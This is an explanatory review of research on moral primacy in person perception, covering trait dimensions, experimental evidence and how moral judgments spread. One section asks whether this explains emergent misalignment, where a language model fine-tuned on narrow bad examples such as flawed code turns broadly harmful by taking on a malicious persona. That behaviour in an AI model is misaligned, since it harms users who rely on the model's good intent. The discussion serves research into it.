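# The primacy of moral character in person perception, and whether it explains emergent misalignment

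## Morality, sociability and competence, and the question about language models

Person perception is the process by which people form, combine and revise judgments of what someone is like. Social psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, and most of them now sort the traits people see in one another into a few broad kinds, including competence, sociability and morality. Competence covers traits such as intelligence and skill, which bear on whether a person can carry out their intentions. Sociability covers traits such as friendliness and humour, which make someone pleasant company but not necessarily good. Morality, or moral character, covers honesty, fairness and trustworthiness, which bear on whether a person's intentions are good. A financial adviser who is quick with figures, remembers the names of her clients' children and hides her fees is high in competence and sociability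 but low in morality. A client who knows all this also forms an overall impression, a single judgment of how positively or negatively they see her. Most people would guess that the hidden fees count for more in that judgment than her friendliness or her skill with figures.

Psychologists call the general form of this guess moral primacy, the claim that morality affects overall impressions more than sociability or competence does. The first question is whether moral primacy is true of people, how researchers tested it, and where it fails. The second is whether it helps explain why training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of human writing. If people organise their ideas of character around morality, and if models absorbed that organisation from what people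 write, then a model may be generalising much like the client who decides from the fees that the adviser is rotten altogether. This hypothesis connects two areas of research, and there is evidence for and against it.

### From warm and cold to three dimensions

Asch (1946), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, read lists of traits to college students, told them that the traits belonged to one person, and asked for a short sketch of that person. In the best-known experiment, 90 students heard "intelligent, skillful, industrious, warm, determined, practical, cautious", and another 76 heard the same list with "cold" in place of "warm". The students then chose the term in each pair of opposites that fitted their impression. In the warm group, 91% chose "generous" over "ungenerous". That group was also more likely than the cold group to describe the person as happy, funny and popular, and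 less likely to describe them as ruthless. Using "polite" and "blunt" in place of "warm" and "cold" made less difference.

However, ratings of honesty, reliability, seriousness and strength hardly changed. Asch used this result to argue against the halo effect, in which a judgment about one trait spreads to traits it has no logical bearing on. If "warm" had simply improved every judgment, people should have rated the warm person as more honest too. Asch thought that people fit traits together into a whole, and that the meaning of each trait depends on the others.

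Two less famous experiments in the same paper are more relevant to moral character. In one, "warm" appeared in a list with "vain, shrewd, unscrupulous, shallow, envious", and most students took the warmth to be fake. One wrote, "I assumed the person to appear warm rather than really to be warm." In the other, 38 students heard "kind, wise, honest, calm, strong" and 41 heard "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous, calm, strong", and both groups wrote down synonyms. For the first group "strong" could mean fearless, just or helpful, and for the second it could mean ruthless or overbearing. These lists differ in kindness and wisdom as well as honesty, so the difference can't be attributed to the moral terms alone. Still, the students interpreted warmth and strength according to what they thought the person's intentions were.

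The data give only weak support to the simpler lesson that later textbooks took from Asch, that warmth dominates impressions. Nauts and colleagues (2014), in a replication also titled *Forming Impressions of Personality*, pointed out that only 6 of 42 students in the original warm-cold experiment ranked warmth as the most important trait on the list, the number expected by chance with seven traits. They repeated three of the experiments online with 1,023 participants. Among those who saw the warm list, 55.3% ranked "intelligent" as most important to their impression and 19.5% ranked "warm" first. Among those who saw the cold list, 36.2% ranked "intelligent" first and 30.0% ranked "cold" first, while 29.2% ranked "cold" last. Nauts and colleagues concluded that competence mattered at least as much as warmth.

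That conclusion also needs some care. "Intelligent" came first in the list, and Asch had found that early traits affect how people interpret later ones, so part of its lead may come from its position. (Psychologists also call this order effect "primacy", but moral primacy is about how much a trait counts, wherever it appears.) Neither version of the list included a moral trait such as honesty, so the warm-cold experiment is not evidence for or against moral primacy, although the two are often discussed together.

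Rosenberg and colleagues (1968) then asked how many kinds of trait there are. In their study, which Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) summarise in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, undergraduates sorted 64 traits into groups that were likely to occur together in the same person. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn these groupings into a map, where traits that people often put together are close and traits they keep apart are distant. Two lines through the map described it well. One ran from socially bad to socially good, with warm, sociable, happy, popular and sincere at the good end. The other ran from intellectually bad to intellectually good, with intelligent, skillful and persistent at the good end. The lines were nearly at right angles, so a trait's position on one was only weakly related to its position on the other.

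"Sincere" is near "sociable" and "popular" on that map. The warmth-competence model that Fiske and colleagues defend also groups sincerity with sociability. In their account, a person who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger means well or ill, which is a judgment of warmth, and then whether the stranger can act on that intention, which is a judgment of competence. Warmth here includes friendliness and helpfulness as well as sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Fiske and colleagues granted that "one could quibble" over whether to separate trust from warmth, but held that the two appear together so consistently that a single dimension is enough.

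The financial adviser is friendly but untrustworthy, and a single warmth score would have to average the two. Goodwin (2015), in *Moral Character in Person Perception*, objected that two-dimensional models conflate morality with warmth and so miss much of how moral character affects impressions. The conflation also makes the older evidence harder to interpret. Some of the findings that Fiske and colleagues cite for the priority of warmth come from Bogdan Wojciszke's laboratory in Poland, which called the dimension morality and included the traits fair, honest and righteous as well as generous and tolerant. Those findings may therefore be about honesty rather than warmth.

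Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group virtue*, explicitly separated morality from sociability. They asked people to rate groups they belonged to, some existing and some created for the experiment, and found that positive traits fell into three clusters: morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy), sociability (likeable, warm, friendly) and competence (competent, intelligent, skilled). When asked directly, participants said that their group's morality mattered more to them than its competence or sociability, though they may have said so because it sounds right. Leach (2014), in *Are we good (enough)?*, described the team's further methods as more subtle. The strongest were two experiments, one that manipulated morality and competence and one that manipulated morality and sociability. Only the group's morality affected how proud of the group its members felt, or how distant from it. These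 results are about people's own groups, and pride in a group is different from an impression of a stranger. Goodwin and colleagues later ran the corresponding tests on individuals.

Researchers still disagree about whether morality and sociability are two dimensions or two parts of one. Landy's dissertation, *Morality, Sociability, and Competence*, argues that they are distinct both in ordinary ideas of personality and in stereotypes of groups. In *Navigating the Social World*, Abele, Ellemers and colleagues (2021) brought together the proponents of five rival models, including Fiske. They settled on a compromise with a "horizontal" dimension for getting along, made up of morality and friendliness, and a "vertical" dimension for getting ahead, made up of ability and assertiveness. They did not agree on which dimension has priority.

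Tests of the compromise have had mixed results. *Ability, assertiveness, morality, and friendliness?* (2025) reports seven studies with 4,577 participants. Morality and friendliness formed clearly separate clusters, but a statistical model with all four parts fitted the ratings no better than one with just the two big dimensions. Barbosa, Carmona-Diaz and Jiménez-Leal, in *Testing Competing Models of Social Evaluation*, compared models with two, three and four dimensions across regional and national stereotypes, arbitrary groups and individuals, and found some support for each. They suggest that the number may depend on whom people are judging. The three-way division is more useful for the adviser and for the rest of this report because it can describe a person who is friendly and dishonest. Morality and sociability can still be related under this division, as long as they are distinguishable.

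### Variation and weight

Much of this dispute is about how many dimensions are needed to describe the differences in people's trait ratings, whereas moral primacy is about how much a dimension counts in the overall judgment. The two are easy to confuse, and a small invented data set shows how different they can be.

Suppose two managers, Ruth and Omar, rate the same four employees for honesty and friendliness on a scale from 1 to 9. They agree on every rating. Each then gives every employee an overall score from 0 to 100.

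| Employee | Honesty | Friendliness | Ruth's overall score | Omar's overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 6 | 8 | 68 | 86 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 62 | 26 |
| Cleo | 4 | 8 | 48 | 84 |
| Dan | 4 | 2 | 42 | 24 |

In the trait ratings, the friendliness and honesty columns both average 5. Each friendliness rating is 3 points from that average, and each honesty rating is 1 point from it. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average of the squared distances, so it is 9 for friendliness and 1 for honesty. Friendliness therefore accounts for 90% of the variation in these ratings. A researcher who could keep only one dimension to describe how these employees differ should keep friendliness.

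Ruth's verdicts are overall scores, calculated as ten times honesty plus friendliness. These multipliers, ten and one, are the weights. Even though honesty barely varies among the four, it accounts for about 92% of the variation in Ruth's overall scores. Omar uses the reverse rule, honesty plus ten times friendliness, so friendliness accounts for nearly all the variation in his. Only Ruth shows moral primacy. No analysis of the honesty and friendliness columns alone could reveal this difference, because those columns are the same for both.

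Principal component analysis is the standard tool for finding the main lines of variation in a table of ratings. The first principal component is the combination of scales along which the cases differ most. The second is the combination, at right angles to the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In the example, the first component is friendliness, with 90% of the variation. That share depends partly on what the researcher chose to ask. Suppose a questionnaire has four sociability scales that rise and fall together and one honesty scale unrelated to them, all with the same spread. The first component will be sociability, with 80% of the variation. It would have been honesty if the researcher had written four honesty scales and one sociability scale.

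In real ratings, people who score high on one good trait tend to score high on others, so the first component is often a general good-bad axis, called the evaluation dimension, that blends honesty, charm and cleverness. Finding this axis is not evidence that morality has special weight within it.

The review by Fiske and colleagues reports that warmth and competence together account for 82% of the variance in how people perceive everyday social behaviour. This figure doesn't show which of the two matters more to an overall judgement. The review also describes a study of 200 trait terms in which the same two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance in global evaluations, with a larger weight for warmth (0.58) than for competence (0.42). But if these are standardised weights, as such figures usually are, they are consistent with the 97% only if warmth and competence correlated at about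 0.94 across the terms. The effects of such closely correlated predictors are hard to separate, so the difference between the weights is weak evidence that warmth matters more.

Weights estimated from natural ratings can also miss the importance of a trait if the people rated barely differ on it. If all four employees had scored 5 for honesty, Ruth's scores would have differed only with friendliness, and a statistician would have found no sign that she cares about honesty, though a single discovered theft would show that she does. Experiments that set a person's honesty, friendliness and skill independently are therefore better evidence here than surveys in which people rate their acquaintances.

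### What a language model learns, and how researchers look inside it

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, in which they run the model over a vast body of text, most of it written by people, and after each prediction slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Nobody writes rules about character into the model. But if a novel reads "He had lied to each of his partners in turn, and when the money ran out he", some continuations are far more likely than others, and a model that predicts them well must have learned something about which traits and deeds go together in human writing.

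Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, using the same kind of nudging. Developers rely on it to turn a general predictor of text into a helpful assistant. The pretrained model can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter with equal fluency. Its persona is the character it is portraying at a given moment, including that character's dispositions and manner. The polite assistant is one of many personas the model could produce. "Persona" here means a pattern in what the model writes, whether or not anything lies behind it.

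Researchers can also examine a model's internal processing. At each stage, the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. To look for honesty, a researcher might average the activations for many passages with honest speakers, do the same for passages with dishonest speakers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is an arrow from "dishonest" to "honest", called an activation direction. The researcher can then measure how far along the arrow a new passage falls, or add the arrow to the model's activations and see whether its answers change.

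Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point the same way. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows at a right angle, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), score 0, and exactly opposite arrows score −1. Length doesn't affect the result, so (6, 8) scores the same as (3, 4). In 4,000 dimensions, two random arrows nearly always score within a few hundredths of zero, so even a similarity of 0.3 can be meaningful. Real activations tend to cluster in part of the space, though, so careful researchers compare their figure with that of unrelated directions from the same model.

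Principal component analysis can be applied to a model's activations as well as to ratings, and it has the same limitation in both cases. It finds the directions along which activations vary most, but these may not be the directions that most affect what the model writes. Similarly, a high cosine similarity between "dishonest" and "cruel" shows that the model represents the two alike, but not that its behaviour depends on either. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes.

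### What the hypothesis claims

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful or malicious behaviour that appears after a language model is fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with hidden security flaws. The behaviour extends to subjects unrelated to the training examples.

Moral primacy could help explain this if three things are all true. Human writing would have to reflect the trait structure that psychologists find in human judgment, with moral traits tied to many others. Pretraining would have to build that structure into the model in a form that affects what it writes. And fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples would have to shift the model's whole persona instead of teaching it one bad habit. The inference account suggests why this last shift might happen. On this view, a model treats training examples as evidence about what kind of character produced them, and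 then portrays that character elsewhere.

The analogy is still incomplete, because the client judges the adviser without becoming dishonest, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's own behaviour. A finding about how people judge others therefore applies to the model only if it uses the same associations to recognise a character and to portray one.

A simpler explanation is also possible. A model might have learned only the evaluation dimension, so that fine-tuning it on any kind of bad example makes it worse in every respect, and morality has no special role. Examples that are bad without being immoral could help to distinguish the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, fine-tuning a model on incompetent or unfriendly answers should spoil its behaviour about as widely as fine-tuning it on dishonest ones. Under moral primacy, the dishonest answers should have a much wider effect.

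## How much morality counts in an overall impression

Psychologists compared morality with competence before they compared it with warmth. *On the Dominance of Moral Categories in Impression-Formation* (Wojciszke, Bazinska and Jaworski, 1998) reported four studies with a total of 342 university students. In the first, students named the traits they considered most important in other people. The most frequent answers were sincere, honest, cheerful, tolerant, loyal, intelligent, truthful, unselfish, responsible and friendly, as listed in *Spontaneous Trait Inferences of Agentic and Communal Content* (Kłosowski, Baryła and Wojciszke, 2022). Only "intelligent" is plainly about competence. In the second study, when students gathered information to form an overall impression of someone, they were more interested in that person's moral traits than in their abilities.

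Those two results depend on what people say they care about, and it sounds better to care about honesty than about cleverness. The other two studies measured how much morality and competence counted when people judged others. In the third, students rated people they knew on moral traits, on competence traits and overall, and the moral ratings predicted the overall rating better than the competence ratings did. In the fourth, they read about invented people who behaved morally or immorally and were skilled or unskilled. According to the handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025), the effect of morality was more than twice as large as that of competence. A person's moral conduct mostly decided whether the impression was good or bad, and competence only made it a little stronger or weaker. The difference was larger among women than among men.

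Later writers often repeat the finding from this work that morality and competence together explained 82% of the variance in overall impressions, but they disagree on what the figure describes. Miazek, Bocian and Myslinska-Szarek (2024), in *Moral character and competence judgments of sexual harassers and fraudsters*, apply it to global impressions of others, Kłosowski and colleagues to attitudes towards people close to the rater, and Fiske and colleagues to perceptions of everyday social behaviour. On any of these readings, it is a combined total and can't show which of the two counted for more, so the evidence for moral primacy is the comparison between the two effects. Judgments of morality and competence also overlap. When Miazek and colleagues had 796 people in Britain read a mock news article about a man accused of fraud or sexual harassment, ratings of his morality and his competence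 correlated at 0.47.

The comparison between morality and competence needs some care. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, pointed out that the fourth study mixed competence with success. In one story, a driver stops to help a woman whose car has broken down. The competent driver gets the car going and the incompetent one fails, so readers may have preferred the competent one for the outcome rather than the skill. Brambilla, Sacchi and colleagues (2012), in *You want to give a good impression?*, noted that the measures of morality in this line of research were broad enough to include "kind" and "cheerful", so some of morality's lead over competence may come from sociability.

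### Separating honesty from charm

*Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation* (Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin, 2014) reports seven studies designed to separate moral character from warmth. Groups of participants first rated 170 traits for how useful each would be in judging someone's moral character, warmth or abilities. The researchers used these ratings to sort traits into four categories. The table gives the average usefulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the 32 traits in their main study of real people.

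| Category | Examples | Useful for judging morality | Useful for judging warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | honest, fair, loyal, courageous | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Moral and warm | kind, humble, forgiving, helpful | 7.30 | 7.47 |
| Warm | sociable, funny, playful, easygoing | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Ability | intelligent, logical, musical, athletic | 3.94 | 3.84 |

This improves on choosing words by intuition, but the categories aren't pure. The moral traits scored above the midpoint for warmth, and the warm traits scored slightly above it for morality. The ability category includes "musical" and "athletic" but not "competent" or "skilled", so the study tests morality against warmth better than it tests morality against competence.

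Landy and colleagues later checked the separation in another way, by having 507 people rate six individuals they knew, such as a parent and someone they disliked, on 18 traits. A model with two underlying dimensions fitted the ratings poorly, and one with morality, sociability and competence fitted much better. When the researchers forced the ratings into two dimensions, morality tended to merge with competence rather than with sociability. A second sample of 414 gave similar results, even though the researchers had added traits that straddle two dimensions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that morality and sociability are simply two parts of warmth.

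In their second study, Goodwin and colleagues asked people how central each of 80 good traits is to who a person is. Centrality correlated more strongly with a trait's relevance to morality (0.64) than with its relevance to warmth (0.46). These ratings show what people believe about traits, but not how they use them to judge a person overall.

In the third study, participants rated people from their own lives on the 32 traits and gave their overall impression of each. The moral traits predicted these impressions best, better even than traits like kindness that are both moral and warm. In these ratings and in ratings of US presidents, the moral traits explained on average almost eight times as much variance in overall impressions as the warm ones, after the researchers set aside the variance that the categories shared. Ability mattered little, except in the ratings of presidents.

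A ratio of eight doesn't show how large either share is. Moral traits that explained 8% of the variance on their own and warm traits that explained 1% would give the same ratio as 40% and 5%. Ratings of acquaintances also don't show whether trait judgments shape the overall impression or the reverse. Someone who is fond of a friend may call him honest because of the fondness, and the honesty rating would then predict the overall impression without having caused it.

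Goodwin and colleagues addressed this problem with experiments that described invented people as high or low in moral character and, independently, as high or low in warmth. In two of the experiments, participants gave their overall impression of such a person in each of 12 roles, including surgeon, boss, close friend and store cashier. Morality had more effect than warmth in 75% of the roles, and the two had about equal effect in the rest. The difference was largest in the roles that people considered most important. Each participant saw the same trait information throughout and never had to compare an honest person with a friendly one, so they were less likely to be giving the answer they thought was respectable.

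The final study used 235 obituaries from the *New York Times*. One group of readers, who did not know the hypothesis, rated what each obituary conveyed about the dead person's character, warmth and competence. Other adults read about these people for the first time and gave an overall impression. Moral information explained more than two and a half times as much variance in these impressions as information about warmth, again excluding the variance the two shared. This result held after the researchers accounted for the obituaries containing more information about character than about warmth. Warmth and competence also each contributed independently to the impressions.

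The obituaries are useful evidence because journalists wrote them, rather than psychologists with a hypothesis. They are still an unusual sample, since the *Times* selects people for their achievements and obituary writers tend to be generous. The ratio also fell from almost eight to about two and a half, which suggests that there is no single figure for how much more morality counts. It depends on which people are being judged and how much they differ in honesty and in warmth.

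### Impressions of an unfamiliar group

Brambilla and colleagues tested all three dimensions, using groups instead of individuals. They asked Italian students to imagine that an unfamiliar ethnic group, the invented "Ortandesi", would soon immigrate to Italy. In the first study, 105 students learned that the group was high or low in one dimension only, described with the three traits Leach and colleagues had used for that dimension. In the second, 112 students learned whether the group was high or low in each dimension, and the study covered every combination. Students in both studies rated their overall impression of the group from 1 to 7.

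| Dimension | Study 1, high | Study 1, low | Study 2, high | Study 2, low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 5.58 | 1.94 | 4.53 | 2.40 |
| Sociability | 4.88 | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.07 |
| Competence | 4.73 | 3.30 | 3.94 | 2.99 |

In Brambilla and colleagues' second study, the difference between high and low was 2.13 points for morality, 0.95 for competence and 0.79 for sociability. Partial eta squared, the proportion of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside, was 0.48 for morality, 0.15 for competence and 0.11 for sociability.

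One objection to these comparisons is that dishonesty and unfriendliness have no common unit, so "low in honesty" may have a larger effect than "low in friendliness" simply because it is a more drastic description. The second study partly answers this, because the students also rated how moral, sociable and competent the group seemed. The descriptions changed perceived morality by 3.00 points, perceived sociability by 3.82 and perceived competence by 3.77, so the moral description was, if anything, the weakest of the three. Yet for each point of perceived change, the overall impression moved by about 0.71 for morality, 0.25 for competence and 0.21 for sociability. The moral description also left perceived sociability and competence almost unchanged, so it did not lower the overall impression by making the group seem unfriendly or stupid as well.

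A related worry is that moral primacy may be partly true by definition, because calling someone "moral" or "trustworthy" is close to calling them good. Brambilla and colleagues had 41 other students rate how favourable the nine traits were, from −5 to 5. The averages were 4.02 for the moral traits, 3.88 for the sociable ones and 3.50 for the competent ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with only about 14 students for each kind of trait, the check could easily have missed a modest difference. It also covered only the good end of each dimension, whereas most of morality's advantage in the first study is at the bad end. A highly moral group scored 0.70 points above a highly sociable one, but a group low in morality scored 1.62 points below a group low in sociability.

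To look for the reason, the researchers ran a third study in which 86 students rated how much of a threat the Ortandesi posed to Italian citizens, values, culture and the economy, and then how much affection, hostility, hatred and suspicion they felt towards them. Low morality raised perceived threat from 2.76 to 3.70, while sociability and competence had no detectable effect on it. (The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.89 for the effect of morality, but its test statistic implies about 0.15.) Morality was also the only dimension with a detectable effect on the overall impression.

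Brambilla and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. On a standardised scale, morality had an effect of 0.37 on the impression. Morality lowered threat by 0.40, and each unit of threat lowered the impression by 0.44, so the effect through threat was 0.40 × 0.44, or about 0.18, which is about half of the total. The remaining direct effect was also 0.18 and no longer statistically significant.

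This is suggestive, but the experimenters varied only morality and measured threat. The scale for the overall impression included hostility and suspicion, which are hard to tell apart from feeling threatened. When the researchers instead treated the impression as the cause of the threat, morality still had some direct effect on threat (0.25). That slightly favours their view that threat shapes the impression, but doesn't rule out the reverse. A story about mass immigration may also have put threat in people's minds from the start.

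### Intentions before abilities

Most of these researchers explain moral primacy by the purpose of impressions. They agree with Fiske and colleagues that people judge a stranger's intentions first and the ability to act on them second, but they treat morality, rather than warmth as a whole, as the best guide to intentions. Landy and colleagues argue that sociability plays a similar role to competence, because a charming person can more easily recruit allies for any purpose.

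Baryła (2014) adds that ability benefits its owner first, while honesty mainly benefits other people. Consistent with this, people's evaluations of others depend more on "communal" traits, which include morality and friendliness, while their self-esteem depends more on "agentic" traits, which include ability and drive. If communal words dominated impressions only because they carry stronger praise, they should dominate self-esteem too.

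On the functional explanation, competence and sociability help people do what they intend. It therefore also predicts, as a simple ranking of traits does not, that these traits should be welcome in someone with good intentions and unwelcome in someone with bad ones. Landy and colleagues describe an early hint of this from Peeters (1992), who found that people wanted their friends to be industrious and practical but wanted their enemies not to be. They wanted both to be trustworthy.

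An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from the weighted sums of the previous section. Suppose four financial advisers are scored on three traits, where *m* is 1 for honest and −1 for dishonest, *s* is 1 for charming and −1 for cold, and *c* is 1 for skilled and −1 for unskilled. The overall impression is 6*m* + *w*(*s* + *c*), where *w* is the weight on charm and skill. In a plain weighted sum, *w* is 2 for everyone. If morality sets the sign of this weight, *w* is 2 for honest advisers and −2 for dishonest ones. If morality has the milder effect of setting only the weight's size, *w* is 2 for honest advisers and 1 for dishonest ones.

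| Adviser | Weighted sum | Morality sets the sign | Morality sets the strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, charming, skilled | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest, cold, unskilled | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dishonest, charming, skilled | −2 | −10 | −4 |
| Dishonest, cold, unskilled | −10 | −2 | −8 |

All three rules give honest advisers a positive score and dishonest advisers a negative one, but they differ in how the two dishonest advisers compare. Charm and skill together add 8 points under the weighted sum, subtract 8 when morality sets the sign, and add 4 when morality sets only the strength.

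The example also shows how average effects can mislead. When morality sets the sign, charm and skill raise one adviser's score by 8 and lower another's by 8, so their average effect is zero. A researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that charm and skill don't matter, although they matter as much as they do under the weighted sum. In the fourth study by Wojciszke and colleagues, skill improved impressions of moral people and worsened impressions of immoral ones, so competence may have looked like a weak influence partly because its effects cancelled out.

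### How charm and skill affect impressions of immoral people

Landy and colleagues tested the prediction in five studies. In the first, 99 undergraduates gave their overall impression of 128 people, each described by one moral trait and one other trait, such as "honest" and "cold". Being sociable or competent improved impressions of immoral people, but less than it improved impressions of moral people. Sociability improved impressions by 1.97 standard deviations for moral people and 1.12 for immoral people, and competence improved them by 1.88 and 1.20.

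The next study gave 640 online participants stories about people pursuing a good or a bad goal. Competence improved impressions of the moral characters by 1.63 standard deviations, but of the immoral ones by only 0.14. Sociability improved them by 1.03 and 0.40, respectively. Both studies fit the rule that morality sets the strength of the other traits, and neither shows a reversal. Some of the weakening may also come from the rating scale, because participants placed immoral characters near the bottom, where there is less room for differences to show.

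The stories also allowed a more direct test of the claim that skill makes a bad person dangerous. Participants rated how likely each character was to succeed. If danger drove their impressions, immoral characters rated as more likely to succeed should have made a worse impression. In the competence stories, they made a slightly better impression, although the benefit was much smaller than for moral characters. People seem to give even immoral characters some credit for being effective.

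Landy and colleagues found the reversal when they asked 113 undergraduates which traits they would prefer a person to have. For example, they told the students that someone was immoral and asked whether they would rather that person were sociable or unsociable. On average, the students preferred immoral people to be unsociable and incompetent, and preferred everyone to be moral. One possible reason is that they thought bad people did not deserve good qualities, so in the next study the researchers described a man called Mike to 225 people and asked how learning about other traits would change their impression of him. If Mike was moral or only slightly immoral, participants said that learning he was sociable or competent would improve their impression. If he was very immoral, learning he was sociable would worsen it. The effect of competence was in the same direction but was not statistically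 significant.

Puzzlingly, bad news about the very immoral Mike also made impressions worse in the Mike study. Participants expected to think less of him whether he was competent or incompetent, and the danger account explains only the effect of competence. In the last study, with 250 people, sociability and competence made no detectable difference to impressions of an immoral person, but further moral information did. Participants expected to think better of a dishonest man if he turned out to be compassionate, and of a callous man if he turned out to be honest.

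There is good evidence that friendliness and skill count for less in an immoral person. Under some conditions they count against that person, chiefly when people state a preference or consider someone thoroughly bad. Brambilla and colleagues found no interaction between the dimensions, but they had only about 14 students for each combination of traits, too few to detect any but a large interaction. They also suggested that interactions appear mainly when a single act reveals both morality and competence. The 128 trait pairs are evidence against that, because they involved no acts.

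Some moral traits are conditional too. Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues (2014), in *When a virtue is not a virtue*, found that people judged a terrorist as morally worse when he was called "dedicated" but better when he was called "kind". *Moral Character* describes an objection from Royzman and Hagan, who argued that people take a "dedicated Nazi" to be dedicated to Nazism but a "kind Nazi" to be kind to everyone, including the victims. When they specified that the Nazi was kind to other Nazis, his kindness also made him look worse. The chapter replies that this difference in scope is part of the ordinary meaning of the words. Both positions fit the functional explanation, because kindness that extends only to fellow Nazis gives everyone else no reason to expect good treatment.

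Landy and colleagues originally claimed that good moral traits are always positive in person perception. *Moral Character*, a chapter from the same research group, calls this too broad, since people sometimes prefer a less moral person who suits their goals. It makes the narrower claims that moral traits are valuable whatever other traits a person has, and that they almost always improve overall impressions, by more than sociability or competence does.

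### The moral primacy model

In 2021 Brambilla, Sacchi, Rusconi and Goodwin combined much of this work in the moral primacy model. They hold that morality dominates at every stage of an impression: what people assume about a stranger, what they try to find out, how they judge the stranger, how they revise that judgment and how they then behave. They give the functional explanation for this.

The evidence for some of these stages is more limited than the evidence about overall impressions. For information gathering, Brambilla and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people chose moral traits more often than other traits when asked what would help them decide whether someone deserved their good opinion. This again measures what people think they need to know.

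Kłosowski and colleagues avoided self-report by studying the inferences people make without being asked. In one experiment, 60 students memorised strings of digits while reading sentences they took to be distractions, such as one about a man returning extra change at a market. Later they had to recall the sentences, and half of them had trait words like "honest" as cues. If a student had already thought "honest" while reading a sentence, the word should have helped them recall it. Students did recall sentences about communal traits better than sentences about agentic ones, but this was also true without cues, so the communal sentences may have been more memorable.

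Across four experiments with 265 participants and three methods, Kłosowski and colleagues found stronger spontaneous inferences for communal traits than for agentic ones, but only when the traits were good. This fits poorly with an explanation based on threat, since people would then have most reason to notice bad traits. The experiments also group honesty with friendliness, so they cannot show that morality in particular takes priority.

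Measuring overall impressions on a single good-bad scale may also favour morality. Baryła reviews experiments in which liking depended more on communal traits and respect more on agentic ones. If people treat "overall impression" as a question about liking, the scale will give too little weight to what they think of someone's ability. However, *Moral Character* cites research in which moral character was central to both respect and liking.

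Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, would give more protection against chance findings. Stellar and Willer (2019), in *Unethical and Inept?*, included two preregistered experiments among six studies with 1,567 participants, but they tested a related question, whether immoral behaviour makes people seem less competent. The agreement between laboratories is reassuring, though some researchers worked on several of the projects. The evidence is geographically narrow, since most of it comes from students and online volunteers in Poland, Italy and the United States. Kłosowski and colleagues cite work that found the distinction between communal and agentic traits in five countries, but people in two countries can share the same dimensions and still weigh them differently. Testing that would require giving the same descriptions to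 people in many countries and comparing how much honesty changes their overall impressions.

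## How a moral judgment spreads to other judgments

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told participants outright that someone was honest or dishonest. People rarely get such labels in everyday life. The adviser's client notices a fee missing from her statement and has to work out what kind of person would leave it out. If she decides the adviser is dishonest, she will think less of the adviser overall and may start to doubt the adviser's skill at choosing investments. Psychologists have studied each of these steps, though mostly in separate experiments.

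### From an act to a character

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier, in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* (2015), argue that people who learn of a wrong act often care less about how wrong it was than about what it implies about the character of the person who did it. Bauman and Helzer, in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*, report that people are especially likely to attribute a transgression to a character defect when they see the situation as a moral one.

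Uhlmann and colleagues suggest that people learn most about someone's character from acts that are rare or extreme, that the person chooses quickly, or that require a sacrifice. People learn less when an act has several plausible motives. Someone who gives to charity may only want to look generous, but there are fewer innocent reasons for stealing.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more a dishonest act can change a judgment of character than an honest one. Suppose the client thinks her adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that in a given year 20% of dishonest advisers and 0.1% of honest ones forge a client's signature. If the client discovers a forgery, the probability that her adviser is dishonest rises from 50% to 20/(20 + 0.1), or about 99.5%. Suppose instead that the adviser returns an accidental overpayment, which 90% of honest advisers and 60% of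 dishonest ones would do. The probability that the adviser is honest then rises from 50% to only 90/(90 + 60), or 60%.

Bad acts usually affect moral impressions more than good ones. Hartman, Blakey and Gray (2021), in *Deconstructing moral character judgments*, report that people have to do more good to earn a good character than bad to earn a bad one. People also lose credit if they fail to carry out a good intention, but gain none if they fail to carry out a bad one.

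If people treat acts as evidence of character, a lesser wrong should sometimes make a person look worse than a greater one. Uhlmann and colleagues describe several experiments with this result. Participants judged it more immoral for a man to beat up his girlfriend than her cat, but thought the man who beat the cat was more coldhearted and sadistic. They judged it more immoral to assault a coworker than to mutter an unheard racial slur about the coworker, but took the slur as the stronger sign of bad character. In a hiring exercise, participants would rather pay another candidate an extra $1 million in salary than hire one who had asked for a $40,000 marble table.

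People can also approve of an act but think less of the person who did it. Participants thought it was right to throw an injured man off a sinking lifeboat to save the other passengers, but they suspected the passengers who did it of acting selfishly and thought less of their character.

Many of the acts in this research are bizarre. Uhlmann and Zhu, for example, compared a man who had sex with a chicken carcass with one who stole a chicken carcass. Participants thought the theft was the more immoral act but the sex was the stronger sign of bad character. Hartman and colleagues point out that such examples confuse impurity with strangeness, and they cite evidence that people expect the strange offender to cause more harm in future. That objection is a problem for theories that give purity a special role. It fits the person-centred account better, because expecting someone to cause harm is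 itself a judgment about the person.

The slur and the marble table are more ordinary, so strangeness can't be the whole explanation. But judgments of an act and of the person who does it don't always differ. Participants judged short selling and short sellers nearly identically.

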